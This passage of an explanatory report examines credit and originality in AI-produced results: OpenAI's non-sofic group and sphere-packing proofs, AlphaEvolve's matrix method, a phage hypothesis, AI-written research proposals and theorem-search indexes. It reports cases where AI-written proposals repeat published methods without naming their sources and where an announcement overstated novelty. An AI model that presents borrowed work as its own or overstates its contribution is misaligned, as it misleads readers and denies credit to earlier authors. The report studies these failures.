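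Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody could find a countable group that wasn't. OpenAI's paper constructs one. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, has explained how the proof draws on two earlier theorems.

Both theorems concern groups with a kind of rigidity called Kazhdan's property (T). When shuffles of a finite set approximate such a group, they define a network whose points are the elements of the set and whose links show where the group's basic operations move them. In 2016 Kun proved that, after negligible changes, this network splits into expanders, which are sparse networks without bottlenecks. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology, studied good approximations whose network is a single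 expander. They showed that if another group's operations commute with those of the rigid group, so that their order makes no difference, that other group must itself be easy to approximate by finite means, in a strong sense.

Kun's theorem gives many separate expanders, but Kun and Thom's needs a single one. Astra's argument matches the separate pieces with one another and extracts one expanding approximation from them. The commuting group is a carefully chosen copy of Thompson's group V, an infinite group that cannot be approximated in the required way. If the group built from these ingredients were sofic, this would contradict Kun and Thom's theorem, so the group is not sofic.

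Thom summarised the proof on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and called it "creative and at the same time elementary", as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

### The charge of misconduct

Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others", and that the pattern seemed completely systematic and pointed to research misconduct. His written statement is milder about motive. In it, he suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or its model has absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it cannot trace its ideas to their sources, and he says he would like to believe the latter. He also had little evidence that the pattern was systematic, since he stopped reading on the second page and inferred that the problem would recur.

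Scientific American described both results as using earlier ideas without proper citation, but according to the Rényi Institute, OpenAI's manuscript on the sofic result explicitly names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as its two principal inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, also thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas. He objected instead to the publicity. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but the papers of 2016 and 2019 showed that work on soficity had not stalled.

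The phrase "on the main result" makes the sentence defensible on a narrow reading, since nobody had exhibited a non-sofic group or improved the sphere-packing exponent. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that the problems had been stuck, and OpenAI's own paper lists recent work that brought both closer to a solution, including the 2020 conjecture that predicted the sphere-packing rate. OpenAI later changed the wording, and Scientific American considered the new version more accurate.

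OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper that week, in line with ordinary academic practice. Mathematicians do often overlook a reference in the first version of a paper and add it when a colleague writes to them. But Miller could find no contact address for the work, tried other ways of reaching OpenAI, and on 16 August still had no answer. The announcement had also treated attribution only as a choice between human and machine. OpenAI argued there that it would be dishonest to claim human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated. That is true, but it leaves open what credit earlier human authors were due. OpenAI said it deeply respected the signers of the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and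 Mathematics, which calls on authors to look for earlier human sources.

Miller assigns responsibility regardless of intent. He argues that an academic who proves a stunning theorem while plagiarising lesser details gets the embarrassment along with the recognition. On this view, OpenAI is responsible whether the model copied the Mellin step or rediscovered it, because OpenAI published the result and could have searched for earlier work.

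### Does recombination count as discovery?

The sofic result stunned Fournier-Facio at first. After he read it as he would a human colleague's paper, he and some colleagues found it less novel than it had seemed. Scientific American concluded more broadly that the model has superhuman patience for fitting pieces together but had made no profound intellectual leap.

Human mathematicians recombine known ideas too, so it is more useful to ask how hard these were to combine. Both theorems about rigid groups were available from 2019. Kun had proved one and helped to prove the other, and Thom knew them as well as he did, but nobody combined them in this way for seven years. That is some evidence for Thom's description of the step as creative, unless the people best placed to find it had been working on other things.

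Later papers partly support the opposite view. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, lists a paper by Fournier-Facio and another by Kun and Thom that construct further non-sofic groups, in versions dated 14 and 20 August. Specialists therefore understood and extended the argument within three weeks, which suggests that it was close to what they already knew. An argument can be close to existing knowledge and still be overlooked, and Thom's word "elementary" fits that reading as well as "creative" does.

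The sphere-packing proof looks stronger on this test. The Mellin identity for these functions had been in print for ten years and the exact rate had been a published conjecture for six, but nobody had proved it. The identity turns the problem into one about a function on a strip of the complex plane. The proof must control that function precisely enough to get the conjectured constant, which takes many pages of estimates. Evidently, those estimates, or the idea of attempting them, had been missing. Miller was deeply impressed by the theorem, and his comparison with an academic who plagiarises "less-critical details" suggests that he did not think the borrowed step was central to it.

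The uncited step still matters for judging what the model contributed. A reader who takes the Mellin transform to be the model's first new idea will credit the model with recasting the problem in a different setting, which is often the kind of insight mathematicians prize most. But the 2016 paper shows that others had already prepared that setting, so the model's achievement is carrying through a difficult argument within it.

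### Rules for releasing AI proofs

In September the argument spread to unpublished work. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on for a year with some help from AI agents. OpenAI said it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was related to Alpöge. A literature search cannot settle a question of priority like this one. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Peter Woit suggested that mathematicians adopt a standard from experimental science, under which anyone who uses AI agents should explain in detail how they got the result, including the training data, prompts and dates. A reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that mathematicians needed to know how these results came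 about to decide how to treat them, and that reproducibility was not the aim.

An advisory group took up the subject the same month. OpenAI, which by then said that a newer model had resolved more than 100 open problems, had approached several mathematicians about forming an external board. The mathematicians instead created an independent nine-member body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Martin Hairer, a member, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from a duty of confidentiality.

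The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean, received more than 600 replies, and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If a company does so anyway and releases a proof that no human yet understands, it says the company should search the literature thoroughly for ideas related to those in the proof and cite the papers that introduced them, *even if the model found the ideas independently*. Under this rule, nobody needs to establish what the model remembered, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in the Mellin case.

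Jiang and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers more ground, since it applies to benchmark scores and formalization projects as well as to claims about open problems. They build it on six kinds of evidence:

- whether the formal statement matches the intended problem;
- what exactly somebody has verified;
- which workflow and resources produced the result;
- whether others can obtain and rerun the materials;
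- what people contributed, and where the material came from;
- originality, significance and outside review.

It is useful to assess verification and originality separately because a company can score perfectly on verification, as OpenAI did with its Lean proofs in August, and still say almost nothing about originality. First Proof, a test of AI systems on research questions, also judges attribution separately from correctness.

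The two August complaints would have needed different remedies:

| Measure | Sphere packing | Non-sofic group |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the ideas in each proof and cite them (AGMAI) | Would very probably have supplied the 2016 reference | Little effect, since the paper named both theorems |
| Do not treat results as marketing (AGMAI) | Little effect on the missing reference | Might have kept "no progress" out of the announcement |
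| Use a neutral repository that records changes and allows comments (AGMAI) | Would have given Miller a place to report the omission | Would not have covered the announcement |
| Publish prompts and a summary of the reasoning (AGMAI) | Could expose a borrowed step but not its source | Little effect |
| Report originality separately from correctness (Jiang and colleagues) | Would have prompted a check of the Mellin step | Would have separated the old theorems from the new link between them |

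The literature search is the only one of these measures that would probably have prevented Miller's complaint outright. It would have to cover the steps of a proof as well as its conclusion. For the sofic result, the manuscript already contained the information, and whoever wrote the announcement only had to use it.

AGMAI also asks companies to say how they chose their problems and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. This information would not have helped Miller or Fournier-Facio, but it helps outsiders judge a large release, such as the one OpenAI made a week later.

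### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the published results cover roughly one in eleven. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations and included protocols in the repository for revising papers and citations. It also promised better citations in future releases. The announcement does not describe how, or how thoroughly, anyone searched for earlier work.

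OpenAI followed some of the other recommendations only in part. It published statistics on the problems attempted and estimates of computing cost, but kept the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository while it looked for a community-run host. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. For nearly all the results, then, outsiders have no record to check for signs that the model found its main idea in an existing paper.

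The early revisions concerned mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs. They regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics.

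As of early December 2026, no result from the release is publicly known to have been found in earlier literature. This is moderately good evidence that the results on the most prominent problems are new, because many specialists had worked on those problems. It is much weaker evidence for the other results, because two months is a short time to check 722 manuscripts. It is not evidence that the individual steps are new.

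One of the most celebrated results has received mixed assessments. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width before, and the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues, assessing its originality, quote the judgement "nothing much". They add that the manuscript proves a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. By that description, the proof is a recombination, like the sofic proof, though its theorem is far more surprising.

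Poor exposition makes borrowed steps harder to notice, because a specialist must work out what an argument is before recognising it as familiar. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, about another of the August results, Henry Yuen complains that the write-up dwells on routine preparation and then introduces the technical crux deep in the paper without comment. Yuen had to ask whether other experts found the calculations familiar. The same difficulty arose in October with hundreds of manuscripts. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warned that the write-ups can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations, and invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. This left volunteers to do much of the search for prior work that AGMAI had asked companies to do before release.

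## Cases from biology, algorithm design and machine-learning research

A theorem has an exact statement, so anyone checking whether an old paper contains it knows what to look for. AI systems have also produced algorithms, scientific hypotheses and research plans. An algorithm can be as exact as a theorem, but a hypothesis usually leaves room for interpretation and a research plan leaves more, so it is harder to say what would count as finding the same one in earlier work.

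### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers) computes each of the 16 entries of the result as a sum of four products, which takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks lets one use Strassen's method on the blocks and again for each product of two blocks, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

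Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best. DeepMind presented the result as an improvement on Strassen's method, "previously known as the best in this setting". It added in its paper that finding a method "with rank less than 49" had been an open problem for 56 years.

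About a week later, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, traced a method with 48 multiplications to a 1968 paper by Shmuel Winograd. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications where the left has two. But a₁a₂ depends only on the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on the second, so one can compute each once and reuse it. Each of the four rows of the first matrix and four columns of the second needs two such products, which makes 16. Each of the 16 entries of the result then needs two more, for a total of 16 + 32 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 with a method that divides by 2, and Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) removed the divisions. If DeepMind's statement is read as saying that 48 was the fewest multiplications for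 two 4-by-4 matrices of numbers, it was therefore half a century out of date.

The older methods work only if the entries commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives the term b₂a₂, where Winograd's identity requires a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. Methods for small matrices are mainly used to multiply large ones, by cutting each large matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, applying the method with blocks in place of numbers, and repeating the process inside the blocks. Winograd's identity fails here because the blocks are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method never swaps the order of multiplication, so it works at every level. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, which take five levels, it uses 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 per cent fewer.

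In a footnote to its paper, quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, DeepMind acknowledges the older methods with fewer than 49 multiplications and explains that they "cannot be applied recursively". The term "rank" also excludes them, since it counts multiplications only in methods that keep the order of the factors fixed. So the papers of 1968 and 1970 do not anticipate AlphaEvolve's result, although the public announcement indicated that condition only with the words "in this setting".

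### A closer precedent from 2024

A less famous paper does meet the conditions. Kaporin's *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (2024) reported a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices over the complex numbers with 48 *bilinear* multiplications. Each bilinear multiplication multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, in that order, and recursive use requires this form. The journal received the paper in March 2024, 14 months before DeepMind's announcement.

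A method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications is a list of 2,304 weights. It is correct exactly when the weights satisfy the Brent equations, a system of 4,096 equations. Kaporin used symmetries to shrink the system and then adjusted the weights numerically to reduce the total squared error.

Specialists have accepted the 48-multiplication scheme as an algorithm. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) acknowledges it in a footnote as a similar earlier result. One could still object that a numerical solution satisfies the equations only up to rounding. Kaporin's companion paper, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, cites a check of the scheme "up to the floating point tolerance". A tiny error does not by itself prove that an exact solution lies nearby, and for some related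 problems, approximate methods can come as close as one likes with fewer multiplications than any exact method needs.

Mathematicians can also test whether AlphaEvolve's method is a rewritten version of Kaporin's. For any invertible matrices X, Y and Z, the product of XAY⁻¹ and YBZ⁻¹ is X(AB)Z⁻¹. Running a method on these altered matrices and undoing X and Z at the end therefore gives a method with different weights and the same number of multiplications. Methods related in this way count as equivalent. Dumas and colleagues found a method equivalent to AlphaEvolve's that uses only rational numbers. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, then proved that no method with real weights is equivalent to Kaporin's. The two 48-multiplication methods are therefore not equivalent, since otherwise Kaporin's would also be equivalent to the rational one.

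This is stronger evidence than exists for the Erdős proofs, where people had to judge by eye whether two arguments were the same. It rules out copying of the scheme itself. Recall is also unlikely because the language models wrote a search program, and that program found the weights. In one example that DeepMind published, the models altered the program's optimiser, starting weights and measure of error over 15 rounds. The models could still have learned from Kaporin's paper that 48 was attainable, or that a numerical search was worth trying. On the available evidence, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the number 48 and found a new scheme that achieves it.

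Most accounts of the result still leave Kaporin out. Epoch AI's open-problems page *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* names AlphaEvolve as the source of the first such method over the complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) also credits the complex case to AlphaEvolve in its introduction, and reduces the number of other operations in an equivalent of AlphaEvolve's method from 315 to 204. The Russian index Math-Net.Ru lists only one paper that cites Kaporin's.

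### A hypothesis about DNA that travels between bacteria

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread by exploiting phages. One family of them, called cf-PICIs, makes its own shells and takes only the tails from phages. Each tail fits only certain bacteria, so researchers were puzzled that cf-PICIs occur in many different species.

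José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had worked on the elements since about 2015. They eventually found that the shells can pick up tails floating outside the cell, including tails from phages that infect other species. Before publishing this, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of programs built on the Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system took two days, and *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that its top-ranked hypothesis matched the laboratory's finding that the elements use the tails of diverse phages to reach more kinds of bacteria.

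The answer was unpublished, so the system could not have taken it from the literature. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

However, the same team had already published the main idea in 2023, in a paper whose title describes the elements as stealing phage tails "to spread in nature". The researchers included that paper in the material they gave the system. At the time they believed that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The remaining discovery was that the tails could come from elsewhere.

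New Scientist, which reported the role of the 2023 paper, suggested that the system might have reached the correct hypothesis simply because it missed the restriction that had held the researchers back. The system's written output could help settle this. If it discusses the restriction and gives a reason to doubt it, the system made the missing step. If it never mentions the restriction, New Scientist's explanation becomes more likely, though the hypothesis is still correct.

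Penadés accepted the main point of the criticism. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told the magazine, and the system had put the bits together. By this account, Dolan's (2025) news report, *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, is too generous in describing the system as having independently deduced the mechanism, since it worked out only the last step without help.

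Penadés also said, as quoted in the discussion thread *sparks of original thought*, that the system had offered four other hypotheses, that all of them made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis is in one respect better evidence of discovery than the famous one. The people who set the question already knew the answer, so their choice of background material could have unintentionally steered the system towards tails, but not towards an idea they had never had. However, nobody knew yet whether the new idea was true, and nobody had searched for it in other laboratories' papers as thoroughly as the critics had searched for the first.

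Comparing the hypothesis with the laboratory's result is also less exact than comparing two theorems. "The elements use diverse tails" covers tails encountered inside the cell as well as outside it, so it resembles both the unpublished finding and the 2023 paper, and a reader can emphasize either resemblance. The test would be more convincing if someone who did not know the answer wrote the question, and if the testers decided in advance which details a hypothesis must contain to count as a match.

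### Research proposals and their unnamed sources

Machine-learning researchers have used language models to write research proposals that describe a method and how to test it. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to assume that AI-written proposals were plagiarised and to look for the sources.

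The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, all new proposals on 12 topics, using Si's published code and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An expert on each topic chose three of five proposals to examine. The other 14 documents were showcase examples, made up of four proposals that Si's team had published and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant portion of the method came from two or three earlier works.

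Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the supposed sources about every score of 4 or 5. They received replies about 18 documents. The researchers kept 12 at 4 or 5 and lowered the other six to 3 or 2. Those 12 give the study's main figure, 24 per cent of the 50 documents. Seven of them matched earlier work part for part, and five borrowed heavily. Six more documents scored 4 or 5, but nobody could confirm the scores. Including them raises the share to 36 per cent. If the researchers who did not reply had agreed as often as those who did, the share would be 32 per cent.

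One published example of what the experts found is a proposal for "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how far to trust a model's answer. Its steps corresponded one for one to those in a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. The proposal used the name "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's sampled answers are to one another. The paper's authors agreed that it was the same method, but the reviewers in Si's study had not noticed.

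The instruction to presume plagiarism probably made the experts more thorough, but also more likely to see similarities, as the six lowered scores suggest. Asking the source authors only partly corrects for this, since people may be too quick to see their own ideas in other people's work. However, the experts had limited time and must have missed some sources. More seriously, nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way, so the study shows that AI proposals often repeat published methods without credit, but not that they do so more often than doctoral students' proposals.

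The two highest scores also describe different things. The five documents with a confirmed 4 may be recombinations, like the proof about the non-sofic group, but they don't credit their sources. Only the seven with a 5 are comparable to an Erdős problem whose answer was already in print. The scores don't show how the borrowing happened. Si's code begins by fetching papers on the topic, so the borrowing could have come from retrieval at run time or from recall of training data.

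### Why the automatic checks missed the copies

The 36 new proposals had already passed a plagiarism check, in which a language model searches the Semantic Scholar database for similar papers and compares the proposal with the ten closest. The check discards only about 1 per cent of proposals. To find out how much such checks miss, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether two models could recognise them as copies.

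| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they had the source beside it, so the main difficulty was finding the source. GPT-4o's 32.7 per cent without any search probably overstates its ability to detect copies, because GPT-4o had written them. Gupta and Pruthi tried the commercial service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar on 36 of the copies, and neither caught any. On the 12 confirmed cases from the expert study, OpenScholar listed the true source once and Turnitin never did.

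These copies were easier to detect than real proposals, since each came from a single paper. Every document in the test was a copy, so a program that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100 per cent, and the percentages don't measure false alarms.

### How exact the claim is, and how well the field keeps track

| Kind of claim | How exactly one can state it | How one looks for earlier work | What stood in the way |
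|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Exactly, once people agree on the wording | Problem lists and review journals, mostly by topic | Other vocabulary, remarks made in passing |
| Matrix method | Exactly: size, kind of entries, number of multiplications | A catalogue arranged by size | A title about equations, few citations |
| Biological hypothesis | In a sentence that can be broad or narrow | Journal databases, which omit unpublished results | Little: the researchers supplied the main source |
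| Research idea | As a series of steps without standard names | Keyword and similarity searches | New names for old steps |

Exactness helps in a different way from good indexing, by settling the argument once somebody has found the earlier work. A single line of algebra shows why Winograd's method does not anticipate AlphaEvolve's, and a proof shows that Kaporin's is a different scheme. No such proof is available for the phage hypothesis, so people can read both texts and still disagree about how much of it the 2023 paper contained.

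Matrix multiplication has an unusually good index of earlier work, an online catalogue hosted by the University of Lille where anyone can look up a matrix size and see the best known method. Yet its entry for this case names AlphaEvolve as the origin of the complex version. Like the list of Erdős problems, the catalogue includes only work its maintainers know about, and even a precise entry can spread a mistaken credit.

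Research ideas do badly on both counts, and they also lack a check that the other kinds of claim eventually face. A proof must be valid, a matrix method must satisfy its equations, and a hypothesis must hold up in an experiment. A proposal only has to look promising to a reader, and a disguised copy of a method that already works tends to do so. Rewriting the proposal without its invented terms before searching removes some of the disguise. For example, a search for "similarity scores among a model's sampled answers" is more likely to find the paper by Lin and colleagues than a search for "semantic resonance".

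## Searching the literature for an earlier solution

Rewording a query helps only if a search can reach the earlier work and part of its text resembles the question. Erdős problems 1089 and 707 both had published answers that met neither condition well.

### Problem 1089: the same number under another name

Problem 1089 is about how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. Erdős asked in 1975 whether this number, divided by d^(n−1), approaches a limit as d grows.

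Feng and colleagues give a short argument, easiest to follow for n = 3. Other mathematicians had studied the largest sets of points with *at most two* different distances. Erdős's number is one more than the size of the largest such set, because any bigger set must have a third distance. One large set consists of every list of d + 1 zeros and ones with exactly two ones, where each list is treated as a point. The coordinates of each point add up to 2, so the points all lie in a flat d-dimensional space. Two points are √2 apart if they share a one, and 2 apart if they don't. This set has d(d + 1)/2 points, and a 1983 theorem of Bannai, Bannai and Stanton shows that no set with at most two distances has more than (d + 1)(d + 2)/2. Both numbers divided by d² approach 1/2 as d grows, so Erdős's number divided by d² does too. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1/(n − 1)! for every n ≥ 2.

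Bannai and Bannai's 1981 remark already gave this answer in different terms. Erdős asked for the smallest number of points that forces at least n distances, while their paper is about the largest set with at most s distances. A mathematician can turn one question into the other in a line, but a keyword search will miss the connection, and a reader of the remark has no particular reason to think of Erdős.

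### Problem 707: one sentence after a theorem

A *Sidon set* is a set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice, such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. A *perfect difference set* is a set of hours on a clock face with v hours, where the clockwise steps between members include every length from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. For v = 21, {1, 2, 5, 15, 17} is an example. Its five members form 20 ordered pairs, one for each length from 1 to 20, and the step from 17 clockwise to 2 is 6 hours. In at least 16 papers published between 1976 and 1997, Erdős conjectured that one can extend every finite Sidon set to a perfect difference set.

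Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. Their proof rests on older results in finite geometry, which restrict doubling:

- If a perfect difference set has an even number of members, at most two of them can have their doubles in the set.
- If it has an odd number of members and two of them have their doubles in the set, then all of them do.

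No perfect difference set contains 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. Suppose one did. It would contain the doubles of 1, 2 and 4, so it would need to have an odd number of members and also contain 16, the double of 8. But 16 − 13 equals 4 − 1, and no difference may occur twice.

While preparing the paper, Alexeev and Mixon learned that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample, {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}, in 1947. They had done what they call a reasonably deep literature search before starting. They also told language models that the result existed, but none could find it. They came across Hall's paper by accident while looking for support for another conjecture.

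Several things had hidden the counterexample. Hall gave it in a single sentence after a theorem, and he was writing about combinatorial designs, which people who solve Erdős problems tend to know less well than number theory. Richard Guy's book on unsolved problems cites Hall's paper two sentences before stating the conjecture, but even Guy did not connect the two. The terminology also makes searching harder, since Erdős used the term "B₂ sequences" as well, and "Sidon set" means something entirely different in harmonic analysis. Hall's paper was also behind a paywall. Searching Google for a passage from its first page returned a result, but searching for text from later pages did not. Alexeev and Mixon suspect that the paywall also kept the later pages out of the models' training data, though Google's index is only indirect evidence of that.

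Hall's paper also contains a formally stated theorem that every finite Sidon set extends to an *infinite* perfect difference set, which uses ordinary differences instead of modular ones. A tool that collects only theorems would therefore extract what looks like a proof of Erdős's conjecture and omit the sentence that refutes it.

Hall's paper had appeared in a famous journal and was well known, so Alexeev and Mixon wondered whether its argument had a flaw or the conjecture was missing a condition. To find out, they had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of Hall's counterexample and their own. The proof took about a week of full-time work and ran to more than 6,000 lines. Google DeepMind's library of formally stated conjectures now lists both examples.

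### General theorems and unpublished proofs

A theorem can also answer a question that it never mentions. Problem 591 asks whether the infinite ordinal ω^(ω²) has a certain property involving two-colourings. Google DeepMind's agent got the answer from a 2010 theorem of Rene Schipperus about ordinals of the form ω^(ω^β). Erdős's question is the case β = 2. Schipperus and Carl Darby had each solved the problem by 1999, but Schipperus's proof was published about ten years later and Darby's never was. The answer to problem 705 was in a doctoral thesis and two articles in the journal *Geombinatorics*.

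Human authors also prove things that are already known. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, cite a study of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv, where most mathematicians post their work. In 2.5 per cent of cases, the authors withdrew the paper because its results were already in the literature. One of these papers, from 2012, proved a corollary of a well-known result by Monsky.

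### Searching by hand and with a language model

Sawhney and Sellke, in their chapter of the collection by Bubeck and colleagues, write that mathematicians usually search by following long chains of references or by trying to guess the phrase an earlier author would have used. Neither method works well on a case like 1089.

A researcher can paste the problem itself into a language model. Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate. They saw no case where it presented a wrong reference as a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Timothy Gowers, another contributor, found that GPT-5 rarely invented references and that even the invented ones could lead to useful, real papers.

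Someone still has to check that the paper answers the question. The 1984 paper on subharmonic functions settles problem 515 only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows certain singularities, which took a careful reading to confirm. GPT-5 later found the same connection on page 27 of a 256-page survey.

AI searches also miss solutions. Tao's register records failures on problems 333, 434 and 707, and notes that an AI system working on problem 481 unwittingly reproduced a published proof. Different systems can fail on different problems. Google DeepMind's agent had identified the 1977 paper for problem 333 before people announced GPT-5.2's proof as new.

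In October 2025, Sawhney and Sellke searched for published solutions to every problem then listed as open and found them for ten. Within about three months, other people or systems had found published solutions to at least five more problems from the same part of the list (333, 591, 705, 707 and 992). By this rough estimate, the October search found solutions for at most two-thirds (10 of 15) of the problems that had them, and fewer if other solutions remain undiscovered. Models have improved greatly since then, so a search today would probably do better.

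### Turning a theorem into a searchable description

Google and most academic databases search for papers, so they are bad at finding a lemma that isn't mentioned in the title or abstract. Two indexes released in 2026 search for individual statements instead.

TheoremSearch, built by Alexander and colleagues, holds 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, 99.5 per cent of them from arXiv. It prepares each one in three steps:

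1. A program extracts the statement from the paper's source file.
2. A language model writes a "slogan", a short description in plain English without symbols. The slogans work best if the model can also read the paper's introduction.
3. A second model converts the slogan into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

For the 1983 theorem on distances, the slogan might be "a set of points with few different distances cannot be too large for its dimension". When a user types a question, the index converts it to a vector too, then ranks the stored statements by the cosine of the angle between each statement's vector and the question's. The cosine is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A question about how many points force many distances should have a vector close to that slogan's, even though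 the wording differs.

Indexing the slogans works much better than indexing the original formulas. With one small model, the right theorem was among the first 20 results for 25.2 per cent of test queries with slogans and 9.0 per cent with formulas.

The main test had 111 queries. Mathematicians wrote them from memory, describing theorems they knew without looking at the slogans.

| Tool | Right theorem in the first 20 results | Right paper in the first 20 results |
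|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 19.8% | Not reported |
| Google, restricted to arXiv | Cannot return theorems | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | Cannot return theorems | 2.7% |

These figures are too high for TheoremSearch in one respect, since every theorem the mathematicians asked for was in its index, and too low in another, since a person can rephrase a query that fails. Results also depend on the size of the collection. In one with only 7,356 statements, the right statement was in the first 20 results about three-quarters of the time. Both chatbots in the comparison are about a year old, and their successors may have narrowed the gap.

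arXiv opened in 1991, so TheoremSearch has little from before then. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Matlas*, describe an index that reaches back to 1826. It holds 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks. Most of this material exists only as page images or PDFs, so a program first converts the pages to text. A language model then works out how each document marks its theorems and definitions, and a second pass records each statement along with the earlier ones it depends on.

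Matlas then "unfolds" the statements. A theorem that reads "every admissible set is finite" can't be understood without the definition of "admissible", which may be ten pages earlier. The program starts with statements that depend on no others, then moves to those that build on them, rewriting each one to include the necessary context from those already finished. A model turns the completed statements into vectors, and the search works much as it does in TheoremSearch.

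Ju and colleagues give no figures for how often Matlas finds a known result, and its coverage has gaps that matter for forgotten work. They chose 180 journals that had each published at least 100 papers between 2007 and 2021, with more than 50 citations to those papers in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians. This excludes any journal that closed before 2007. They could also collect only some of the papers from the chosen journals. Both indexes are built from labelled statements such as theorems and lemmas, so Hall's counterexample, a sentence of ordinary text after a theorem, would probably be missing even if the paper were included.

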